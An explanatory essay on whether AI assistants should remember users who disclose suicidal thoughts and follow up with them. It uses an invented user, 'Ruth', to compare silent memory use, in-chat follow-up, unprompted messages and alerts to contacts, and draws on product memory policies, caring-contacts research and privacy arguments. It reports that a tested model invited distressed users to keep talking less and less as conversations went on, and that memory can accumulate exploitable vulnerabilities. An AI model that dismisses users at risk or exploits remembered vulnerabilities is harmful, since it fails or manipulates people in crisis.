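# Should AI assistants remember users at risk and follow up with them?

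## How AI assistants remember users and how they could follow up

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in everyday language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI are among the most widely used. People use them for recipes, code and homework, and some also tell them about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other crises. In 2023, an assistant normally began the next conversation with no memory of such a disclosure. All four companies have since added persistent memory, which is information about a user that an assistant stores after one conversation and can use in later ones. Each company therefore has to decide what its assistant should do about a user at risk, meaning a person whose conversations suggest a serious danger to themselves, above all suicide or self-harm. The assistant could keep the disclosure in memory, raise it in a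 later conversation, contact the person without waiting for them to write, or do none of these.

An invented case helps distinguish the options. Ruth has used an assistant for a year to plan meals and edit her work emails. Late on a Monday night, she writes that she has been thinking about killing herself. The assistant replies with sympathy and the number of a crisis line. Ruth thanks it and closes the app. On Thursday, she opens a new conversation and asks for help with a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler.

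*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports that many people come to confide in a chatbot the way Ruth did. They begin with mundane tasks and disclose something sensitive only once they trust the assistant. They then trust it enough to confide in it, but it has neither the discretion nor the accountability of a clinician or a friend.

### Four ways to act on what Ruth wrote

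The company could use the memory without telling Ruth. Its software would add a note about Monday to the model's input, and the model would write a more careful answer. The note might change nothing in a letter about a boiler, but it might matter a good deal if she had asked how to find a new home for her cat, because giving away a pet can be a sign that someone is preparing to die.

In an in-chat follow-up, the assistant raises the earlier crisis after the user has opened a new conversation. For example, it helps Ruth with her letter about the boiler and then asks how she has been since Monday. This doesn't interrupt her, because she opened the app herself, but she now has to decide whether to talk about Monday night when she came for help with something else.

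Re-contact means that the assistant messages a user who has not opened a conversation. For example, the assistant sends a notification to Ruth's phone on Wednesday afternoon to ask how she is. If she never opens the app again, such a message is the only way the assistant can reach her directly.

A third-party alert goes to someone other than the user, such as a parent or a friend chosen in advance. In Ruth's case, her sister would get a text suggesting that she check in on Ruth. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version that ChatGPT already offers adults.

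The more drastic of these acts don't technically depend on the milder ones. Silent use and in-chat follow-up both require persistent memory. Re-contact may not, because if the assistant schedules Wednesday's message during Monday's conversation, the system needs only a stored instruction, a time and permission to send notifications. An alert to Ruth's sister could go out on Monday night with no memory beyond the conversation in progress, provided the company has the sister's phone number. So a company can build any of these without the others, and Ruth could reasonably welcome one and refuse the rest.

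### How persistent memory works

All four assistants run on large language models, programs that produce text in response to text. A model draws on patterns it learned in training and on the prompt, which is the text the app gives it at that moment. Each time Ruth sends a message on Monday, the app gives the model a prompt containing the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far (or as much of it as fits), and her new message. The assistant can therefore refer to something she wrote ten minutes ago. Chatting does not change the model, so when Ruth starts a new conversation on Thursday, the model has nothing from Monday unless other software adds it to the prompt.

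An assistant has to store something about a user before it can follow up. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, when it published *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). The early version kept a list of notes, which ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that". Anything not on the list was lost, and old notes became outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and writes up what seems useful about the user, so ChatGPT can remember a detail without being asked. OpenAI calls this process dreaming, and in June 2026 it announced a stronger version in *Dreaming*.

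The 2026 version also revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July. If the process changed "is thinking about suicide" to "thought about suicide in October", it might spare Ruth a label that no longer fits, or it might record the danger as past while she is still in it. OpenAI's published examples concern travel, shopping and meals, so they don't show how the process handles a crisis.

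Claude's older memory system summarized a user's chats into a single text and refreshed it every 24 hours. The current system saves separate topics during the conversation, as Anthropic explains in *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A fact from one conversation is then available in the next.

Stored notes affect an answer only when software copies some of them into the prompt. The software can add a short summary to every new conversation, as Claude's older system did, but it has to search a longer history. When a user asks Claude about an earlier conversation, the software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (October 2026), ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the added context is likely to improve the answer.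 Ruth's prompt on Thursday might therefore contain the company's instructions, a few lines recording that she rents her flat and likes short sentences, and then her request about the boiler.

This way of choosing suits personalization better than safety. A boiler has no obvious connection with suicidal thoughts, so a search for relevant context may well leave out Monday's conversation, even when the system works as intended. To include it, a company has to select notes by seriousness as well as by subject. OpenAI has built a separate store for this, the safety summaries it introduced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Even a perfect search would solve only part of the problem. Min and colleagues point out that memory is not the same as therapeutic continuity, because an assistant can have the right fact in its prompt and still fail to recognize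 when it matters.

### What users can see and delete

Ruth may want to know what the assistant has kept. Claude's settings list everything in memory by topic, and she can open, edit or delete each one. ChatGPT offers a summary of what it may use, but OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details, including those it considers unsuitable to display there. Even if the summary were empty, ChatGPT might still have kept something from Monday's conversation. Under an answer, ChatGPT can also list the past chats or saved notes that contributed to it, but that list may be incomplete too.

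If Ruth deletes Monday's conversation from ChatGPT, a memory saved from it can remain, because ChatGPT stores the two separately. To remove the information, she has to delete the chat, the saved memory and any other copy, such as a file or an email in a connected account. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Claude also keeps memory entries from a deleted conversation until the user deletes them too. In Gemini, if the information is also in a connected app such as Gmail, the user has to delete the chats and disconnect the app, because Google says Gemini could still get it from either one.

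To limit in-chat follow-up, a ChatGPT user can highlight an item in the memory summary and select "Don't mention this again", which makes future references less likely but doesn't delete the original source. According to *Dreaming*, users can also say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. Ruth could ask ChatGPT never to raise Monday again, or to raise it every time, but she would have to know about the setting and think of it during a bad week.

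Each of these products also lets users have a conversation outside memory. ChatGPT and Gemini call this a temporary chat, and Claude calls it an incognito chat. Somebody who plans to talk about suicide could choose one beforehand, but Ruth had not planned to talk about it.

### What the four assistants keep by default

Few people will review their memory settings in the middle of a crisis, so the defaults matter. Claude's memory is on by default for free and individual paid accounts, and off in organizations until an administrator turns it on. ChatGPT's memory also appears to be on by default for individuals. When OpenAI extended it to past chats in April 2025, the company reassured users who had "already opted out", which implies that everyone else was included. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved notes, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

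Gemini required more deliberate consent, at least in the spring of 2026. Its main memory feature, Personal Intelligence, was opt-in and available only to adults in the United States who paid for a Google AI plan and chatted in English. Once a user had set it up, it was on by default in every new chat. The feature draws on past Gemini chats and any Google services the user connects, such as Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. If a user connects Search, Gemini could therefore draw on searches that the user never mentioned in a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a simpler option, in which adults type in facts for Gemini to keep or ask it in a chat to remember something. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user changes the setting.

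Meta AI began to remember details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger at the end of 2024, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). By March 2026, its app and website were saving details that users asked it to remember and others that the system identified as relevant. "Memory updated" then appears after the message. Meta AI shares memories across a user's linked accounts. Meta also personalizes answers with the user's age, gender and activity across its services.

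The companies differ most over health, and their rules determine whether Monday's conversation enters memory. Anthropic's rule is the clearest. Since August 2026, Claude has not stored sensitive subjects, including health, in memory unless the user turns on a setting for them, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic does not list suicidal thoughts, but they would seem to belong under health. So by default, Claude would have no memory entry about Monday when it helped Ruth with her letter on Thursday. If she had a paid plan, she could still ask Claude to find Monday's conversation, because the search of past chats is a separate feature.

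The first time Claude declines to save something because it touches on a sensitive topic, a one-time notice lets the user turn on a setting that allows Claude to save such things. The timing could be awkward for someone like Ruth, who might get this question about memory settings during the Monday conversation, just after writing that she wants to die. If she ignored the notice and changed the setting a week later, Claude would not go back and save what she had written.

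OpenAI has moved the other way. In 2024 it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user explicitly asked. *Memory in ChatGPT* does not repeat that assurance. It tells users that sensitive information they share can appear in memory, and it recommends an unpersonalized temporary chat to avoid this. The change makes engineering sense, because a process that summarizes someone's whole chat history will pick up health details unless something filters them out. It also means that if a ChatGPT user mentions suicidal thoughts, ordinary memory may keep them.

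ChatGPT users cannot opt out of every use of context. Even with memory off, OpenAI allows "limited safety and security uses of context" in rare, high-risk situations, and the same exception applies to temporary chats. Ruth could stop ChatGPT from remembering her meals, but she could not opt out of the safety use of context about Monday.

Meta's rules are harder to apply to her. Meta AI may save details on certain topics only when the user explicitly asks, and it does not save details that are "unsafe in nature". Meta does not say which topics these are or what counts as unsafe, so a disclosure of suicidal thoughts might fall under either rule or neither. Google's help page for Personal Intelligence lists no separate setting for health. Users control what Gemini knows by choosing which apps to connect and by turning personalization off for individual chats.

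### Messages that arrive before the user asks

To follow up with users, a company needs a way to reach people who have not opened the app. Companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or a partner, already message users first. Among the general assistants, ChatGPT has been able to do this since at least September 2025, when OpenAI launched a daily digest called Pulse. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced it with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". Each night the system went through a subscriber's memory, chat history and feedback to choose topics, and the next morning it delivered them as cards, such as a dinner idea or the next step in training for a triathlon. OpenAI screened the topics for harmful content and did not present Pulse as a way to check on anyone's welfare.

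OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026 and moved daily updates into scheduled tasks. It said in *ChatGPT Pulse* that proactive features had been most useful when they were personalized, led to some action and left the user in control of the content. With a scheduled task, the user tells ChatGPT what to do and when, and the result can arrive as a phone notification or an email. By October 2026, free accounts could have three active tasks, each running at most once a day. Plus subscribers could have five and Pro subscribers fifteen, with updates as often as every hour, according to *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Tasks can also use information from ChatGPT Health, the product's section for health data, where that is available.

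Ruth could in principle use this on Monday night. She could ask ChatGPT to message her every evening that week and ask how she is, or ChatGPT could suggest it and wait for her to agree. This would be much easier to defend than messaging her without her agreement.

OpenAI already sends one kind of recurring message that users don't have to request. When a user connects a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature, the system may automatically create a weekly update, which the user can pause or delete. Sending Ruth an unrequested message about Monday night would take little more engineering, but it is harder to know whether the message would help her.

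### How many people this concerns

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first estimate comes to roughly 1.2 million people a week. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* is based on this figure.

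For these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of danger, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used a detection system to flag real conversations. Because these signs are so rare, small errors in flagging have large effects on the estimates. If the system wrongly flagged one harmless user in a thousand, it would produce a rate of about 0.1%, two-thirds of the published figure, even if no one were at risk. OpenAI acknowledges that it tolerates some false positives in order to catch more of the real cases, but it did not publish the error rate. The system will also miss people who only hint at their distress or say nothing about it. The true number could be higher or lower than 1.2 million, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

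The percentage for messages includes implicit signs and the one for users does not, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a meaningful figure. OpenAI also reported that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people are in more than one group, so the percentages can't be added to get the total share of users in trouble.

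ABC7 News misreported a figure from the same announcement, saying that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. The 9% comes from a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which an automated grader scored the new model at 91% compliance with OpenAI's standards. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Compliance also covered more than giving out a helpline number.

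By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI did not give a new figure for the share of users who have suicidal conversations. If the October 2025 share of 0.15% still held, about 1.35 million users would have them each week. This is an extrapolation, because the models, the users and possibly the detection system have changed since then.

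An in-chat follow-up can reach only those who come back, so the most useful number for follow-up would be how many of these people open another conversation within a few days, as Ruth did. OpenAI did not report this number in either announcement, so nobody outside the company can say whether her return on Thursday is typical.

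## The case for remembering and reaching out

People who favour reaching out worry most about users who, unlike Ruth, never open the app again. The case for contacting them comes from suicide prevention, where staff and volunteers have written to or called people after a crisis since at least 1969. Advocates of this practice had human senders in mind, so extending it to an assistant requires a further argument.

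### Contact that makes no demands

During the Second World War, Jerome Motto served near the front in Belgium, and a woman named Marilyn wrote to him from home. Her letters were friendly and mundane, and according to Behavioral Health Link's *The Most Underrated Lifesaver in Crisis Care*, they kept him steady. Years later, they led Motto, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, to wonder whether similar letters might help people who had left a psychiatric hospital and wanted no more treatment.

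Motto thought suicidal people would feel less isolated if someone concerned about them kept in touch for a long time. For this to work, that person had to start the contact and make no demands. Both conditions suited the patients he had in mind, who had declined further care or dropped out of it within a month. A service that waited for them to ask would probably never hear from them, and a letter urging them to book an appointment would only repeat an offer they had refused.

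The letters were a few lines long. In each one, the person who had interviewed the patient in hospital wished the patient well and said the staff would be glad to hear back. Each letter was worded differently and responded to anything the patient had written in reply. Clinicians now call such a message a caring contact. Motto expected little from any single letter but hoped the effect would build up over the years. In his trial, patients who received the letters had a lower suicide rate for the first two years.

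The letters also gave some patients a way back into treatment. Having refused help once, they were embarrassed to ask for it or didn't know how, so in a new crisis they turned to the person who had been writing to them.

Even a notification asking Ruth how she is falls short of Motto's standard, because a question calls for an answer, and that is a small demand. A message hoping that her week has got easier, and telling her she needn't reply, would be closer to what Motto had in mind. An in-chat follow-up has the same problem if the assistant asks about Monday while Ruth is trying to write to her landlord.

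Nobody has established why caring contacts might work. The usual explanation, which Motto proposed, is that they make people feel connected, but *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*, the protocol for a trial with veterans and service members, notes that researchers have not formally tested it. This matters for AI because an automated message may lack the part that helps if the benefit comes from knowing that a particular person remembers you. Software might do nearly as well if people benefit from a well-timed reminder that help exists.

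### Following up after a crisis call

John Draper makes a similar case for crisis lines. Draper helped build the network behind 988, the American suicide and crisis line. According to Behavioral Health Link's *988's Evolution*, he left to join that company because many callers needed more than one call, text or chat. Draper has long experience of the problem, but he also has a commercial interest in the argument because the company sells software for managing follow-up.

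Draper, in *988's Vital Missing Piece*, describes each follow-up as "a deliberate choice to reach out when that person might be struggling" to do the same. Motto's point therefore also applies to people who have already asked for help once, because they may not find the strength to ask again.

Draper also argues that a crisis line needs the second call to learn whether the first one helped. Without it, the line can count calls and measure how quickly staff answered, but it doesn't know whether the caller is safer. Similarly, an AI company can't tell whether Ruth ever called the number it gave her.

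A second conversation can also cover different topics. Megan Stone, who manages clinical best practices at the 988 line, explains in Crisis Now's *The Vital Role of 988 Lifeline’s Follow-up Contacts* that counselors spend the first call on the immediate danger. The situation behind the crisis usually remains the next day, and the caller may say more about it in a follow-up. Stone's examples of what people need next include an appointment with a therapist and getting their utilities restored. Ruth's boiler may likewise be less of a change of subject than it seems.

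In a 2018 study of six crisis centers, about 91% of callers who received follow-up calls said the calls helped keep them safe. That is their own judgement, and it can't show what would have happened without the calls. Unlike a user who gets an unexpected notification, they had also been able to choose whether a counselor would call again.

### Three kinds of continuity

Medicine has a broader idea that covers both the letters and the calls. Haggerty, Reid and colleagues (2003), in *Continuity of care*, reviewed 583 documents from general practice, nursing, mental health and other fields to find out what people meant by the term. They concluded that continuity is the degree to which a patient experiences separate episodes of care as coherent, connected and suited to their needs and circumstances. They identified three kinds:

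- Informational continuity is the use of past events and personal circumstances to make present care fit the patient. A doctor who reads last month's notes before an appointment provides it.
- Management continuity is a consistent approach to a health problem that adapts as the patient's needs change. It often depends on a plan that several professionals share.
- Relational continuity is an ongoing therapeutic relationship between the patient and one or more people who provide care.

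Mental health care also involves what Haggerty and colleagues call continuity of contact, in which the team stays in touch with patients, monitors their progress and helps them get services. An assistant that followed up with users would be imitating this.

Persistent memory could supply some informational continuity, perhaps more than a clinic's records do. Haggerty and colleagues observe that written notes tend to cover the medical condition, while staff usually just remember a patient's values and preferences. An assistant that has planned Ruth's meals for a year may have a good deal of information about her values and preferences. It could also support management continuity by keeping a safety plan (a list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call) and returning to it each time. Its ability to offer relational continuity is much more doubtful.

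The best evidence for this case concerns lasting relationships between patients and doctors. *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations* (Engström, André and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 observational studies covering more than 15 million patients. It concluded, with moderate certainty, that people who kept seeing the same GP probably had a 10–15% lower risk of premature death. In one of the studies, patients who had been with their GP for more than 15 years had 25% lower odds of dying than those in a one-year relationship. But illness can affect whether someone keeps the same doctor, and a practice that retains its doctors may be better run in other ways. The review also covered ordinary patients and did not examine suicide.

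The evidence is weaker for people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression. *Relational continuity may give better clinical outcomes* (Engström, Hansson and colleagues, 2023) found 17 usable studies with about 300,000 patients. Among American veterans who also had a substance use disorder, those with a visit every quarter had 28% lower mortality a year later. Only one study, of 121,933 veterans, looked at suicide, and only one of its three analyses favoured continuity. The review concludes with low certainty that continuity "may prevent" premature death and suicide.

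An English study points the other way. *Primary care contact, clinical management, and suicide risk following discharge* compared psychiatric patients who died by suicide in the year after leaving hospital with similar patients who lived. Among those who died after the first three months, an average of 72% of GP consultations had been with the GP they saw most, compared with 74% for the living patients. So the two groups saw a familiar GP about as often, at least among patients with enough consultations to measure.

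### The weeks after hospital

The practical case for reaching out is strongest where the health system loses contact with people. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 35% of patients attend a follow-up appointment within a week of leaving hospital, and 55% within a month. One of the two sources for these figures covers Americans with schizophrenia on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, so the figures don't describe every discharged patient. Rates elsewhere vary, but missed follow-up is common. In American commercial health plans in 2021, 48% of psychiatric patients had a follow-up within a week.

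Suicide risk is greatest soon after psychiatric discharge. *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge* cites a meta-analysis that found a suicide rate of about 2,950 per 100,000 person-years in the first week, or roughly 57 deaths for every 100,000 people discharged. From one to five years after discharge, the rate was about a sixth as high.

*Follow-Up Timing After Discharge and Suicide Risk* (Che, Gwon and Kim, 2023) followed 76,462 adults in South Korea after a psychiatric admission, of whom 1,536 died by suicide. Those who had an appointment within seven days had an 18% lower risk of suicide than those who had none within 30 days. The reduction was 45% for people with schizophrenia, and there was none for people with anxiety disorders. The paper gives a margin of error of 17% to 20% for the overall reduction, which is surprisingly narrow for 1,536 deaths, so the estimate is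 probably less certain than it looks.

*Association of Timely Outpatient Mental Health Services for Youths After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Fontanella, Warner and colleagues, 2020) studied 139,694 Americans aged 10 to 18 on Medicaid. Those who had an outpatient visit within a week of leaving hospital had a 56% lower risk of suicide over the next six months, after adjustment for differences between the groups. That figure is based on only 22 deaths, eight among those who had a prompt visit and 14 among those who did not. Before adjustment, the difference was not statistically significant, and it would have nearly disappeared if three of the 14 deaths had been in the prompt-visit group instead.

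Neither study randomly assigned patients to a visit, and people who turn up may already be more hopeful, or have a relative who drives them there. In both studies the follow-up was an appointment with a professional, which is much more than a phone notification. The research does support the timing, because many people have no appointment during the dangerous period after discharge, and an assistant that someone already uses every day is available throughout it. Ruth, however, has not been in hospital. Her risk is probably well below that of a newly discharged patient, so there is less harm for a message to prevent.

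### When the model stops asking

Even within a single conversation, a model may become less likely to keep talking about suicide. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested this with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They wrote scripts for five fictional clients, each of whom disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness, depression or a past suicide attempt, in separate messages. Forty-three therapists and trainees put the messages into their own words, sent them to the model and assessed 829 of its replies.

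Only 14% of the model's replies invited the client to say more, and these invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. At the seventh message, an invitation was 16% as likely as at the first. If the client disclosed past self-injury in that seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%.

The model still expressed sympathy and encouraged the client to seek support nearly every time, and it became more likely to name the danger as the client disclosed more. But it seldom encouraged the client to keep talking. Judd and colleagues argue that this can feel like dismissal or abandonment, particularly to someone who turned to a chatbot with things they couldn't tell the people around them. They also cite clinical research which found that asking about suicide does not put the idea into someone's head.

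Every message in the experiment both added a risk factor and made the conversation longer, so the invitations might have become less frequent in any long conversation, even one without risk factors. The experiment also tested only one model, roughly as capable as GPT-4o mini, which current assistants surpassed long ago. The rates are therefore weak evidence about today's products, though these are worth checking for the same failure.

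Supporters of follow-up can extend the argument from one conversation to the next. An assistant that remembers Monday's conversation might help Ruth with the boiler on Thursday and not mention Monday. If she knows that it remembers, she may conclude that what she wrote was unwelcome, or she may equally be relieved. The study doesn't show which is more likely, because the therapists played clients within a single conversation.

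### The argument from knowledge

The most direct argument for reaching out is that the company already has Ruth's disclosure and could message her at almost no cost. Now that assistants have persistent memory, it can't easily claim that its assistant had forgotten Monday's conversation by Thursday. OpenAI already sends some users a weekly finance update they didn't request. A company that can do that but sends Ruth nothing has chosen not to, and it should be able to defend that choice just as it would have to defend a message.

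I think of this as an argument about where the burden of proof lies.

It doesn't show that sending the message is the right choice. Staying silent is also a decision, and it can be a good one, just as a surgeon's decision not to operate often is. If unprompted messages upset people or drive them away, a company that knows about Monday has good reason not to send one.

Saying that the company "knows" may also be misleading, since probably no employee has read what Ruth wrote. The company has text on its servers and perhaps a score from a detection system, and a mistaken score could lead it to send a worrying message to the wrong person.

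The argument also seems to reward companies for knowing less, which is an odd result for people who want assistants to remember. Claude does not store health information in memory by default, so Anthropic would seem to deserve less blame than a company that keeps the disclosure and does nothing. Supporters of remembering can fairly reply that declining to remember is also a decision. But Anthropic's decision protects privacy, so the dispute then depends on whether follow-up does enough good to outweigh that.

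Some organizations already act on this kind of knowledge. *Managed care updates of subscriber jail release to prompt community suicide prevention* describes an American trial that uses a health insurer's data to identify members who have just left jail and sends them caring contacts, such as "We are here for you if you need anything – you matter to us". Members can receive these messages without having told the insurer that they were suicidal. Ruth told the assistant directly, which arguably gives the company a stronger reason to respond.

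### Neither clinician nor friend

The obvious objection is that an assistant has no standing to check on anyone, because it is neither a clinician nor a friend. A therapist who calls has training and legal duties, and a friend who calls has given up part of an evening. An automated message to Ruth involves none of these, and it is misleading if it says the assistant has been worrying about her.

Supporters can reply that follow-up has never been limited to clinicians and friends. Research staff sent Motto's letters, which contained no treatment. In 2012, trained volunteers answered most of the calls in the American crisis line network, and Draper credits them with making follow-up possible when there was little money for it. The insurer is neither a clinician nor a friend. A caring contact takes little expertise, and the assistant may be the only one Ruth has told. The assistant could tell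 her that the message is automated, that she needn't answer, and how she can reach a person.

This reply refutes the claim that only a professional may check on someone. It is weaker evidence that software can take over the job, because all these precedents relied on people. Behavioral Health Link, which sells follow-up software, insists that the work must be "deeply human" and calls it a relationship. Motto's patients could write back to someone who had met them, and some returned to care through that person. Before a company contacts Ruth unprompted, it would need to decide who or what will answer if she replies that things have got worse.

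## The case for leaving contact to the user

Ruth closed the app on Monday night. On the opposing view, the company should respect that and let her decide when to return to Monday's conversation. The assistant would still respond fully whenever she wrote and help her set up a daily check-in if she asked. It would not bring up that conversation unprompted or send her a message she hadn't requested.

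People who hold this view object to an AI company sending the messages, because it has an unusually detailed record of the people it would be writing to and earns money when they return. They can still accept that some users at risk never come back, and that a message might have helped a few of them.

### An uneven memory

Friends forget most of what they tell each other. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that forgetting is useful because it lets people forgive, change and leave embarrassing episodes behind. It also limits how far either friend can use the past against the other.

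Persistent memory upsets this balance. Dorri and Zwick define memory power asymmetry as an imbalance of power that arises when one side of a relationship can record, keep, retrieve and combine their shared history far better than the other. That side can choose which parts of the past to bring up, as the company's software would if it picked Monday night out of a year of conversations for an in-chat follow-up. The other side will struggle to dispute that account. The imbalance exists even if the company never misuses the record, because Ruth may choose her words differently if she expects them to be kept.

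The assistants' memory is selective, so Dorri and Zwick overstate when they write that the digital partner never forgets. Ruth can scroll back through any chats she hasn't deleted, but she can't fully see what the software has inferred from them.

### How vulnerabilities accumulate

Dorri and Zwick use the term "vulnerability accumulation" for the way a long record comes to reveal someone's fears, insecurities, temptations and money troubles, and therefore where that person is easiest to influence. Even ordinary remarks can reveal this.

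Suppose that in January, Ruth asks for cheaper recipes because her employer has cut her hours. In March, she wants to soften an email to her manager and mentions that she can't bear people thinking she is lazy. In June, she falls out with her sister. By autumn, before Monday's conversation, she is writing mostly after midnight. A stranger would learn little from any one of these exchanges, but could see from all of them that Ruth is short of money, afraid of disapproval, and awake at a predictable hour without the person she would normally call.

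A kind person could use this knowledge to send Ruth the right message at the right moment, and a lender could use it to sell her a loan. Because the same knowledge makes both messages effective, a company that gets good at checking on Ruth also gets good at manipulating her.

Dorri and Zwick offer a theory without data, but *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 65 people. In 96% of cases, there was no sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to save the memory. About half of the memories described the user's state of mind. One recorded that the user had felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another recorded a fear of failure. Most of that half, however, were fairly harmless wishes and preferences, and only about 7% of all the memories described emotions.

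Memory can also lead people to reveal more. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes from American census data, such as age, income and disability. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant that could consult its memory and 80 with one that couldn't. A model then tried to infer the attributes from the accumulated record. By the later conversations, the record revealed more when the assistant had used its memory, and the gap generally grew over time.

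This happened because the assistant mentioned or assumed something from an earlier conversation, the user confirmed it or let it pass, and the software recorded it again. Refusing to talk about a subject didn't help much. In one version of the test, simulated users tried not to state their attributes. When they declined to discuss their health insurance, for example, the model became more likely to guess that they had none. An assistant could likewise infer something from Ruth saying she would rather not talk about Monday.

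None of the 24 attributes concerned suicidal thoughts. The only check with real people was a pilot with eight participants, whose results were in the same direction. The experiment is better evidence of how a record grows than of how people behave after a crisis.

Dorri and Zwick suggest letting old entries fade and storing sensitive subjects separately. A company could keep Monday's disclosure in a store that advertising and ordinary personalization never use. This would protect the most sensitive fact, but the rest of the year's record would still show when Ruth is lonely and short of money. She could delete that record too, if she found every copy, but she would lose the help with meals and emails that made the memory worth having.

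Kaneko and colleagues tested a simpler remedy. They instructed the assistant not to state, assume or ask about a user's attributes unless the user raised them first. The record then revealed about as much as it did without memory, and the answers remained as helpful. In Ruth's case, this rule would leave contact to her, because the assistant would keep its memory but wait for her to mention Monday. The rule doesn't help someone who wants to talk but can't begin.

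### Who gains when Ruth comes back

OpenAI can profit from Wednesday's message even if it doesn't help Ruth. The message might well bring her back to the app. If she uses ChatGPT's free plan, OpenAI gets another chance to show her an ad. If she pays, she may be more likely to keep her subscription.

Its usual measures of success could make this worse. If staff tested two versions of the message and kept the one more people opened, they might well choose the one that made people feel guilty about not replying.

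OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system may use memories and recent chats to choose an ad if the user has personalized ads and memory turned on. OpenAI says "We don't optimize for time spent" and promises that advertisers never see anyone's chats or memories. It also promises that ads won't appear near conversations about mental health, so Ruth should not have seen one on Monday. But OpenAI does not explain there whether that conversation could affect the ad she sees under Thursday's letter to her landlord.

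A company can also change its promises. In 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). OpenAI announced its ad tests in January 2026, after internal documents had projected a $14 billion loss. By August, it allowed some health ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March (Southern, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026).

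The best reply is that, with Ruth's consent, a crisis line or a charity could write to her instead, in a message that needn't link back to the app. That would remove most of the AI company's profit from the message. But the company would still decide whom to refer, and a second organization would learn something Ruth had told only a chatbot.

A company still has a conflict of interest if it leaves contact to the user. Follow-up costs money, particularly if people have to answer the replies, and it might expose the company to lawsuits. The company could choose to wait for the user because waiting is cheap, then describe that choice as respect for her autonomy.

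### When people stop confiding

Some people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they expect nothing to come of it. A user quoted in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) liked that it "leaves no trace and generates no paperwork". A participant in *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders, talked to ChatGPT to avoid burdening someone else. If an assistant checks on such people, it may lose what drew them to it.

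Clinicians have long known that patients hide suicidal thoughts when disclosure has consequences. Speaking of Suicide (2025) quotes an old account of a patient who stopped mentioning her suicidal thoughts because she noticed staff watched her closely whenever she did. It also cites an Australian study in which 39% of adolescents and young adults with suicidal thoughts said they hadn't told their therapist. In *Non-disclosing youth*, about a quarter of participants said they had kept quiet because they worried a professional would not keep the information confidential, the most common reason listed.

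Other studies describe the same fear. Patients in *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness* worried that after telling their GP, they could no longer "decide who gets to know". In *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, the most prominent reason for concealment was the wish to avoid hospital. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a counselor out of uncertainty about the reporting laws.

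These people were afraid of being sent to hospital or of their parents finding out, and a notification asking Ruth how she is doesn't threaten either. The evidence therefore counts more against alerting third parties than against following up with the user. Still, an unexpected message would show Ruth that the company had flagged and kept what she wrote on Monday, and she might reasonably wonder what else the company would do.

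In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that if courts hold companies liable whenever a user comes to harm, companies will protect themselves with blunt responses, such as giving out the 988 number at any hint of distress or ending the conversation. They argue that some users would then feel ashamed or dismissed and say less. They also believe that people are more candid with chatbots partly because the companies generally don't contact the police. Their article is an opinion piece about liability and mandatory reporting, so it doesn't show that a friendly check-in would make users say less. But a company worried about lawsuits might send check-ins mainly to prove that it had done something, and users may notice.

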